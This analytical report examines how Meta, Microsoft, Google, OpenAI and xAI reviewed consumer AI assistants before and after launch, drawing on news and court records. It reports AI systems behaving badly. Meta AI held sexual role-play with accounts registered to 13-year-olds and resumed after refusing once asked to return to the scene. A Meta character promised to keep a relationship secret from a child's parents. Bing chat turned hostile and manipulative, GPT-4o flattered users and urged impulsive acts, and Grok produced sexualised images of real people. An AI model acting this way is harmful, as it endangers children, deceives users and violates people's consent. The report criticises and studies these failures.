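The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) tested the released products. Beginning in January 2025, its reporters held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and with user-created characters. Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. It often refused at first or changed the subject, but a tester could usually get past this by asking it to return to the previous scene. One character, which claimed to be a 12-year-old boy, promised an adult man not to tell its parents that they were dating.

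Better age checks would not have prevented the conversations with the 13-year-olds' accounts, because Meta already had the age on record. A Meta employee described the same fault in an internal note, citing several red-teaming examples in which "within a few prompts, the AI will violate its rules", even after a user gave their age as 13. The newspaper does not date the note, so Meta may have learned of the fault only after the release.

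Meta called the newspaper's tests manipulative and said that such use was "not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The criticism has some merit if the tests are used to estimate how often real teenagers had these conversations, since the testers were trying to produce them, but it doesn't excuse the fault. After the newspaper shared its findings, Meta made a version of Meta AI for teenagers' accounts that refused to go beyond kissing. Building a stricter version evidently didn't require a scientific breakthrough, and nothing suggests that Meta failed to do so before launch only because it was a few weeks short of time.

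That version still had other dangers. In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a US group that rates media for families, advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI. It reported that the product readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and misled teenagers by claiming to be real. The group tested what the chatbot could do but did not count how many teenagers it had harmed.

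### The leaked content standards

Also in August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta rulebook called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in an investigation carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rulebook was more than 200 pages long and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

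Under these standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could comment on a child's attractiveness, and one example listed as acceptable admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. It could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Markey pointed out that Meta does not officially allow children that young on its platforms. Whoever wrote the example about the eight-year-old had therefore considered that young children might use the chatbot anyway, as a context review should, but still approved a terrible answer.

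Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Engadget was told they were hypotheticals, which is a weak defence, because staff use the examples in a rulebook to learn what its rules mean. The passage about the eight-year-old may well have been a mistake. It is harder to believe that the general permission was a mistake, since staff were building romantic chatbots for under-18s in March 2024.

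The standards may also have made testing less useful. A tester who applied them would have marked a romantic reply to a 14-year-old as acceptable, no matter how long the review lasted. Markey asked whether Meta's red-teamers used the document. Hawley (2025), who chaired a Senate subcommittee on crime, demanded every version of it and asked who had approved the policies and how long they had applied. If an earlier version banned romance with children, the date of the change would show whether staff had loosened the rule to fit the product.

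Some of the chatbots' behaviour also contradicted decisions that Meta now cites in its defence.

| Issue | Reported position by March 2024 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' romantic chats with underage characters | Block them | Still possible in April 2025 |
| Explicit chats with younger teenagers | Block them | Meta AI had them with accounts registered to 13-year-olds in early 2025 |
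| Romantic chats with teenagers | Staff were building chatbots for them | The rulebook permitted them until August 2025 |
| A way for parents to turn chatbots off | Rejected | Meta announced one for AI characters in October 2025 |

If Zuckerberg ordered the first two restrictions, as Stone says, Meta either did not carry out the order or did not make sure the restrictions worked. A tester with a teenager's account could have checked the second restriction in an afternoon. Meta's best defence of its chief executive therefore implies that its testing before launch was poor, or that nobody acted on the results.

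### The test of June 2025

In June 2025, Meta tested how well another chatbot product protected children from sexual exploitation, and the product reportedly failed about 67% of the time. The result came out during the New Mexico trial, in Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). Meta had not released the product, so the figure doesn't measure how often the chatbots that teenagers were already using failed.

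Red-teamers choose questions that they expect to cause trouble, so the 67% figure does not mean that two thirds of children's conversations would have gone wrong. To interpret it, a reader would need to know the prompts, the number of attempts and the definition of a failure. The court's final decision does not discuss the test.

Even so, the figure shows that a serious fault can be found quickly. If each attempt has a two-thirds chance of exposing the fault, and the attempts are independent, three attempts have only a 1 in 27 chance of all missing it. A review that missed such a fault would have been badly designed, whatever its length. If Meta held the product back because of the result, its review worked and the company could act on a warning when it chose to, which makes the history of its earlier chatbots harder to excuse.

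### Rivals or a principle?

People familiar with Meta's decisions told The Wall Street Journal that the company's approach changed after the 2023 Defcon hacker conference, where contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was far harder to provoke than its rivals', but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta loosened its limits and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would give teenagers access to chatbots that would engage in sexual fantasy.

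The most quoted evidence of a competitive motive came later, in autumn 2024, when Zuckerberg reportedly told managers, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this." He complained that they had been slow to make the chatbots more like human friends and asked why the chatbots needed such strict limits. At a staff meeting in January 2025, he urged employees not to repeat the mistake of dismissing short videos like TikTok's as not "social" enough.

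The autumn remark came at least six months after the decisions in the court filing, so it cannot show why he made them. It does fit the account of what happened earlier, after Defcon. In both cases, he is said to have worried that caution would make Meta's product less attractive.

The principle of "choice and non-censorship" is a plausible reason for letting adults talk about sex with a chatbot. It explains the treatment of teenagers less well, and it barely explains the rejection of parental controls, since an off switch would have given families another choice. The meeting summary reportedly described Zuckerberg as wanting to frame the "narrative" around these principles, so they may have been a way to present the policy rather than the reason for it. But people can also present sincere beliefs carefully, and Meta has denied that he resisted adding safeguards.

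Competition does not fully explain Meta's choices either. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was alone among its leading peers in allowing romantic role-play, so it was not simply matching Google or OpenAI. Smaller companies did offer sexual companions, and Meta may have feared losing users to them. But it might have wanted people to spend more time on its apps even without any rivals. The records are stronger evidence that Meta put commercial ambition ahead of caution than that any particular rival forced its decision.

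### The verdict and the rules for teenagers

The New Mexico trial did not decide whether Meta had reviewed its chatbots properly. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) summarises the state's main claims, which concerned misleading statements about safety, recommendation algorithms, weak age checks and addictive design. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026) reports that a lawyer for Meta told the jury the company had disclosed the risks and "did not deceive anyone". In March 2026, the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

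Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the rest of the case without a jury. On 6 August, he ruled that Meta had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole, and ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for young people's mental health treatment. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) contains only a few paragraphs on chatbots, but they are directly relevant to what a review should find. Biedscheid observed that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers get round its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as instructed. He concluded that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

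Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from simulating such interactions with a minor. The rule for under-18s is stricter than the position Zuckerberg reportedly took in 2024, because it protects older teenagers and covers romance as well as explicit sex. However, the orders exclude WhatsApp, where Meta's chatbots are also available. Biedscheid also refused to appoint an independent monitor, so the state will depend largely on Meta's own twice-yearly reports.

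The order lasts five years, but an appeal would pause that period if Meta posted a bond. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the company plans to appeal and has no deadline for introducing the measures.

Elsewhere, teenagers depend mainly on rules that Meta sets itself. In October 2025, Meta executives Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off private chats with AI characters. They also said that Meta used AI to identify users who claimed to be adults but were likely teenagers. The Associated Press (2025) noted that parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI itself, which would keep "age-appropriate protections" by default.

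Meta went further on 23 January 2026, saying it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had a new version with parental controls, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the new characters would keep to subjects such as sport and education, and that Meta had given no date for them. The suspension came three days before the state's filing became public. It did not cover Meta AI, although some of the worst conversations in The Wall Street Journal's tests had been with that assistant.

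### When extra weeks help

In an invented example, reviewers have a 50% chance of finding a fault, and executives have a 10% chance of acting on it if they do. The review then prevents the harm 5% of the time. Enough extra time to guarantee that reviewers find the fault would raise this to 10%. Raising the chance that executives act to 80%, with no extra time, would raise it to 40%. Meta's staff had already found the danger of romantic chats with teenagers, so extra time could have helped only with finding faults, which was the smaller part of the problem.

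Extra weeks of testing help most with finding faults that are serious but rare. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 1,000, testers who hold 100 conversations have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. They need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance. Extra time also helps a team check that a new restriction works in long conversations, in every language and on every app.

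A few weeks of extra testing would be far too short to assess some dangers. One Meta employee wrote that the mental health effects of bonding with fictional chatbots were largely unknown, and that the company should not test them on young people. Lauren Girouard-Hallam, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that rigorous studies of young users were probably at least another year away. If nobody yet knows whether a companion is safe for a 13-year-old, in practice the company can either launch it for adults only or accept an unknown risk on the child's behalf, and another month of testing would not change that choice much.

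Delaying a launch can also give overruled staff time to win the argument, but only if someone has the power to delay it. According to The Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to limit companions to older teenagers. Safety staff kept lobbying and enlisted more senior executives, and in late 2024 he agreed to bar teenagers' accounts from characters that users had created. If Meta had held the release until that argument was settled, those teenagers would never have had access to the characters.

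At Meta, that person would have needed the power to stop a launch that the chief executive wanted. The company could, for example, require its head of child safety to approve any chatbot for users under 18, and let only the board of directors overrule a refusal, with its reasons in writing. The requirement would also have to cover changes to existing products, because a veto on new launches alone would not have stopped anyone from loosening the early chatbot's strict limits after Defcon.

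## Can faults be corrected after launch?

The early-release view assumes that companies will notice faults after launch and repair them quickly. Meta's chatbots are a poor test of this assumption, because staff had warned of the main danger and executives overruled them. Four other launches are better tests, because either the company explained its mistake or outsiders counted the results.

| Launch | Fault | First correction | Days from launch |
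|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat, 7 February 2023 | Hostile replies in long conversations | A limit of five questions per conversation | 10 |
| Google's AI Overviews, 14 May 2024 | Absurd answers taken from jokes | More than a dozen changes, announced on 30 May | 16 at most |
| GPT-4o update, 24 April 2025 | Flattery, and approval of bad ideas | New standing instructions for the model | 3 |
| Grok's image editing on X, 29 December 2025 | Sexualised pictures of real people | A restriction to paying users | 10 |

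All four companies acted within 16 days. But a first correction may only limit the damage, and in two cases somebody had noticed a problem before launch.

### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft opened Bing chat to people on a waiting list, and some of them soon got disturbing replies. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives examples from journalists. The chatbot claimed to a Verge reporter that it had controlled its developers' webcams. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his spouse did not love each other.

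Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, explained that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, which also sometimes copied the tone of the person questioning it. On 17 February, ten days after launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation, well short of that length, and 50 per day. This crude limit contained the fault by removing long conversations from the product. Users asked for longer chats, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60. The limit per conversation reached 30 on 1 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Business Today (2023), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said it had taken several months of extensive work to make long conversations dependable again, and that Bing still often gave wrong answers.

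Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that only public use could have exposed the problem, saying such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint posted on Microsoft's own support forum on 23 November 2022, almost 11 weeks before the launch. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, reported that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had insulted him and told him nobody would listen to him. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those journalists got in February, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing.

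Semafor reported that the customer service representative who answered complaints on the forum seemed to have no idea what they were about. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

The Indian trial was a limited release to real users, and it supports half of the argument for early release, because real use revealed the fault. But apparently nobody who could fix it was reading the complaints. The first correction took 86 days if counted from Gupta's post, instead of ten.

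Microsoft's testers could also have found the fault themselves. In a second post under the same title, Microsoft reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A tester or a simple script could have kept asking questions for that long. Microsoft did learn from the preview that people used a search chatbot for "social entertainment", which was harder to predict.

### Google's answers from jokes

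AI Overviews are AI-written answers that Google places above its ordinary search results. 9to5Google (2024) noted that Google had run the feature as an experiment for a year before opening it to everyone in the United States. People soon posted examples of absurd answers, including advice on how many rocks to eat and a suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

Google's account of the errors, *AI Overviews*, traces the advice to eat rocks to a satirical article that a geological software provider had republished. The system relied on the satire because hardly any serious pages discussed eating rocks. According to Google, the system also picked up jokes from discussion forums, such as the advice to put glue on pizza.

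The answer about rocks is the only fault in these four launches that only the public was likely to find. Google says it had tested the feature with red-teaming, samples of typical searches and a share of live traffic. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, so typical searches would not have included the question. The answer about glue is harder to excuse, because keeping cheese on a pizza is an ordinary cooking problem and a reviewer could have predicted that the web pages the system used would include jokes. A test set of satirical articles and sarcastic forum posts would have shown whether the system could recognise them.

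Google announced its changes in a post on 30 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024), though it had already removed some bad answers. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions and relied less on satire and on forum posts that might mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of search. Like Microsoft's limit, this reduces errors by making the product do less.

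It is hard to tell from Google's figures whether this worked. The company found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Those policies cover harmful and obscene material, so a harmless falsehood would not count. The figure also counts unique queries, so a bad answer seen by a million people counts the same as one seen by a single person. Counting embarrassing screenshots is no better, because many were fake. Google said, for instance, that the alarming answers about smoking while pregnant had never appeared.

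### The update that users liked

OpenAI has given the fullest account of a mistake. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, whose most serious safety tests had reportedly taken a single week before the original release. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

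OpenAI trains such a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the effect of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them separately would probably have missed the fault.

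OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though none specifically reported flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

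A staged release protects later users only if the company measures what could go wrong. OpenAI's A/B test was a small staged release, and it failed because it measured whether people liked the model. If people like being flattered, testing a larger group would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Microsoft had a similarly reassuring figure in Bing's first week, when 71% of preview users gave its AI-powered answers a thumbs-up.

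OpenAI's correction was the fastest of the four. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could move quickly because it had an older version to go back to, which a company launching a new kind of product does not have.

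OpenAI then promised to test for flattery, to let personality faults block a launch, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. The launch is good evidence that a company can correct a fault quickly. But OpenAI could have taken all three steps before April, so the launch does little to show that it had to release the model to find the fault.

### Grok's image editing

Elon Musk's company xAI owns the social network X and makes the chatbot Grok, which has a public account there. At the end of 2025, users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine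 days Grok generated more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

Outsiders noticed almost at once. On 31 December, the detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the images it was monitoring, according to Indicator. AI Forensics, a European non-profit group, published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published larger estimates later that month.

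| Who counted | What they examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | Google's Gemini model judged apparent age | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; staff checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
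| CCDH | A random 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted classification, scaled up to all 4.6 million images | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 showed children, or about 23,000 |

The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. The New York Times counted only women, while CCDH also counted men and children and included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would cover Musk's bikini picture. None of the counts shows how many images depicted a real person who had not consented. CCDH is an opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023 and lost in the first court, but the newspaper's separate, more conservative count was still well over a million.

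The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents the estimate as a minimum, "at least" 23,000.

X first restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, called this "a welcome development" but kept its new investigation open.

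The second restriction only partly worked. Grok's public account largely stopped putting women in bikinis, but it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the restriction did not cover Grok's own app and website. Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Reuters found that Grok made sexualised pictures even after reporters warned it that the people in them were vulnerable or would feel humiliated. Months later, WIRED found explicit fakes of famous women among Grok's public creations, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

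One tester with one photograph could have found this fault before launch. The danger was also well known, since other "nudifying" tools already existed and xAI had offered a "spicy mode" for adult images since the previous summer. The misuse was foreseeable, so the case gives almost no support to early release.

It is still not public whether anyone at X or xAI assessed the risk beforehand. The European Commission is investigating whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the service, as EU law requires for changes with a critical effect on risk. Ofcom is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). As of the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had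 made no finding on that question.

### How many people a fault reaches

Suppose that an assistant holds 100 million conversations a day and makes a serious mistake in one of every 100,000, or 1,000 a day. The fault would affect 4,000 conversations if the company took four days to correct it, and 60,000 if it took sixty. These figures are invented, but the scale is realistic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the update that made it flatter users.

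Before launch, testers would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a fault this rare at least once, and automated tests would find it only if they included the situation that triggers it. The early-release view is right that real use is a better test for such faults.

Yet a company can put an assistant into real use without releasing it to everybody. If the company starts with 1% of users, the assistant will have a million conversations a day and make ten serious mistakes. Even if the company takes sixty days to correct the fault, only 600 conversations will go wrong, far fewer than in four days at full scale.

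The drawback of a small release is that complaints arrive more slowly. Suppose one affected user in 100 complains and the company needs ten complaints to recognise the pattern. Then 1,000 conversations go wrong before the company understands the problem, whatever the size of the release. This takes one day in a full release and 100 days in a release to 1% of users. If the repair then takes three days, another 3,000 conversations go wrong in the full release but only 30 in the small one, for totals of 4,000 and 1,030.

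A company with a rival close behind will not want to wait 100 days, and it does not have to. It can recruit people who agree to let staff read their conversations, so that staff can look for faults instead of waiting for complaints. Gupta's unanswered forum post shows how little a company gains from a small release if nobody is assigned to look for faults.

Staged release matters most on a platform that can reach everyone at once. A new website usually gains users gradually, so its early faults affect fewer people even without a planned staged release. The owner of a search engine or social network can switch an assistant on for its whole audience. Google expected AI Overviews to reach hundreds of millions of people within about a week and more than a billion by the end of the year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. Microsoft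 instead admitted people to Bing chat in steps from a waiting list that millions had joined, as OnMSFT's *Microsoft pushes Bing Chat's daily turn limit to 120* (2023) describes. Bing chat's hostile replies were very widely publicized, but only people who had asked to try a preview could receive them.

Staging would have helped less with Grok, because many of the people it harmed had not asked it for anything. If X had given image editing to only 1% of accounts, users would have made fewer pictures, but they could still have used a photograph of anyone. The fault was not rare either, since sexualised images of children made up about one in 200 of CCDH's sample, 500 times the rate in the invented example.

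### Faults that a quick correction misses

The case for early release is strongest when a fault shows quickly and people can easily undo its effects. Someone who reads advice to put glue on a pizza will probably look for another recipe. Most people who got a hostile reply from Bing could close the window. In such cases, a correction within days prevents most of the harm.

A company cannot fully undo the harm caused by a sexualised picture of a real person. X can delete its own copy, but not the copies other people have saved. X was also slow to delete its own copies. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still available, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that people could still open some removed images through a direct link. A fast correction prevents harm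 to later victims but does little for people already pictured. Only a check before launch could have protected them.

Withdrawing OpenAI's flattering update likewise could not undo an impulsive decision that someone had made over the weekend. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) examines harms linked to chatbot flattery, in response to a New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". Such accounts are a reason to take the fault seriously, but they cannot show how much of the harm came from the update, because chatbots also flattered people before its release and after its withdrawal.

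Dependence builds slowly, so a company may not see it in time to correct it. Common Sense Media (2026) criticised Grok's companion chatbots for "streaks" and relationship levels that unlock special clothing, which it said create dependency and unhealthy attachment. It was judging the design and did not measure how many people became dependent. If 1,000 people a day begin to use a companion in a way that will harm them, and the harm takes 90 days to show, 90,000 people will have begun before the first case is visible. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters about two years after it released its companions, and a habit can form in much less time.

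Companies' usual measures may even count dependence as success, because someone who is becoming dependent comes back every day. High usage can hide more obvious faults too. On 6 January 2026, while Grok was still generating images that undressed people on request, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

A review before launch cannot settle for good whether people will become dependent on an assistant, because their habits change. OpenAI wrote that, by the spring of 2025, people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This is a good reason to study real use, but not to give a companion to everyone at once. To detect dependence, a company would have to follow a small group of adults for months and ask about their sleep, mood and time with other people.

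## How the companies' review practices compare

A company needs a procedure that sets out who looks for problems and who decides, both to find faults before launch and to act on complaints afterwards. The procedures at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are the best documented. Much less is known about Google's since 2023, and very little about Snap's or xAI's. Most entries in the table come from the companies' own accounts, and "unknown" does not mean that a company has no rule. The years show when each entry applied.

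| | Google | Microsoft | Meta | OpenAI | Snap | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is review mandatory?** | For some subjects, such as children (2023); now unknown | Yes (2026) | Yes, though software decides most cases (2025) | For the most capable models (2023); otherwise unknown | UK law requires a DPIA (2023); company rule unknown | By law, for major changes to X (2026); company rule unknown |
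| **Who can stop a launch?** | Senior leaders, with reviewers advising (2023) | No named person (2026) | Usually the product team itself (2025) | Executives, and the nonprofit's safety committee (2025) | Unknown (2023) | Unknown (2026) |
| **Context, or only the model?** | Some of each, for Bard (2023) | Both (2024–2026) | The product, as its team describes it (2025) | Mainly the model, in outside tests (2025) | Personal data; little on teenagers before the fifth DPIA (2023) | Unknown (2026) |
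| **When does it start?** | During design (2023) | During design (2026) | While engineers write the code (2026) | On early versions of a model (2025) | First DPIA dated three days before launch (2023) | Unknown (2026) |
| **How much is automated?** | Unknown (2023) | Sorting of cases and part of the testing (2026) | Up to 90% of assessments planned (2025) | Part of the testing (2025) | Unknown (2023) | Unknown (2026) |
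| **Do outsiders test?** | "Trusted testers" (2023) | Yes, specialist firms and government institutes (2026) | Unknown for its own products (2026) | Yes, under contract (2025) | Unknown (2023) | Unknown (2026) |
| **What is published?** | Yearly updates on its AI principles (2019–2022) | A yearly report with counts and cases (2026) | A general description (2026) | Summaries of outside tests (2025) | No DPIA; the ICO described them (2024) | Unknown (2026) |

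Apple postponed its new Siri in March 2025, which shows that someone at the company could stop a launch, but not who decided or under what rule.

### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

At Microsoft, an employee who plans to release a generative AI product answers a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to sort the product into a category and select the requirements it must meet. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft rewrote the sorting rules and added checks on whether products are put in the right category. Asking for facts is sensible, because an engineer can reliably say whether a product remembers earlier conversations but may be a poor judge of whether that is dangerous.

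Some products then go to a central team for what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses review. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Because the test includes misuse, a product team can't avoid review by declaring that its companion chatbot is only for adults. The central team includes engineers, lawyers and social scientists. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the team often sets requirements stricter than the company's general ones.

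Copilot Voice, a spoken version of Microsoft's assistant, went through this review before its release in October 2024. Testers attacked both the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the finished assistant, with and without its extra safeguards. To keep the assistant from imitating a real person's voice, the product team added a mechanism that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices a user can choose. Because this safeguard is part of the product, testing the model alone would not have shown whether it worked.

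Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, had something close to a full context review. Its team considered what people leave out when they describe their symptoms, and designed the product to ask follow-up questions. Someone with calf pain, for example, may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. More than 250 clinicians helped assess the product, as did members of the public. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected American users aged 18 and over, because it had done its research with that group. Snap could have applied the same rule to My AI in 2023, since a company that hasn't tested an assistant with teenagers can leave them out of the first release without delaying it for anyone else.

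Microsoft also has a new policy for assistants that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. It requires product teams to limit humanlike behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. The policy addresses the dangers that Meta's staff raised about companions in 2024.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, about a quarter of which arrived in the last year of that period. The number it stopped is unknown. The reviews of Copilot Voice and Copilot Health both ended in a release, but Microsoft chose which cases to describe. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a collection of companies' statements about their AI practices, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce sufficiently. But this promise is part of its framework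 for the most dangerous abilities of advanced models, so it may not help a reviewer who objects to an assistant's advice to teenagers.

### The board Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the procedures of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, well before ChatGPT. Microsoft described them to the British government in October 2023. A model that crossed a capability threshold the two companies had agreed on needed the board's review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff wrote up the risks they had found, the tests they had run and the safeguards they had added. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed each product built on these models, since it could add safeguards in the product and measure their effect.

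Splitting the work this way makes sense, because the people who know a model best may know little about a search engine's users. But the board could review only what somebody brought to it, and Microsoft ran its Bing trial in India without asking the board.

The product review had gaps too. Microsoft says that before the preview, testers extensively checked Bing chat for problems in ordinary use, without trying to break it. Yet the company launched it with no limit on the length of conversations, and later listed such a limit among its safeguards in the document for the British government. Microsoft had the right kind of test, but either the testers' conversations were too short or nobody acted on what they saw.

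It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. Microsoft now also builds its own models, such as MAI-Thinking-1, which it released as a public preview in August 2026. A board created to review OpenAI's models might not cover them.

### Who can stop OpenAI

In December 2023, Anna Tong of Reuters reported that OpenAI was setting up an internal group of advisers. It would examine safety reports, then pass them on to both the executives and the board. The executives would decide, and the board could reverse their decision. This would give the reviewers a way to report beyond the people who wanted to launch, which Google's reviewers lacked when they advised against Bard.

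OpenAI's nonprofit parent gained firmer powers in 2025, when the company changed its legal structure. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the change, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. One lets the nonprofit halt the release of a model. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes a provision that lets it do so even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This matters for consumer assistants because a chatbot can be bad for teenagers without coming near a threshold for biological weapons.

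Transformer also noted that nearly the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company. The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and is not allowed to join the company's board. Transformer judged that the members who serve on both boards largely defer to Sam Altman, the chief executive.

Kolter testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" (quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review. This testimony is rare evidence of a review body using its power to hold up a release. Its weight depends on details missing from the quotation, such as which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether a rival was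 about to launch.

AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* summarises a video deposition from the same trial by Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had falsely told her that the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. The summary describes this board as internal, though it has the same name as the one shared with Microsoft. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site.

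Accounts of the trial differ on whether that model was eventually reviewed. The lawyer's contention is only one side's argument, and his client owns a competing AI company. Murati's sworn statement is better evidence, but it concerns what Altman said about the need for a review, so it does not establish whether one took place.

### What OpenAI's outside testers may do

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outsiders. Some organisations run their own tests on early versions of a model, and others check OpenAI's methods. Specialists, such as biologists, try realistic tasks and judge how much the model would help a novice. For GPT-5, some testers received versions without the usual safeguards, and several could read the model's reasoning.

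While OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, outsiders spent several weeks reviewing how the company had estimated the worst possible misuse. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest. This is useful because a company that has to explain its rejections publicly can't ignore an inconvenient recommendation without anyone noticing.

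OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Its contracts are more restrictive. In the excerpts it published, testers need OpenAI's written approval before publishing research, and their own findings on an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. The company says it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers have published critical details. But a tester who finds a serious fault a week before launch cannot warn the public without permission from OpenAI, which has an interest in launching the model.

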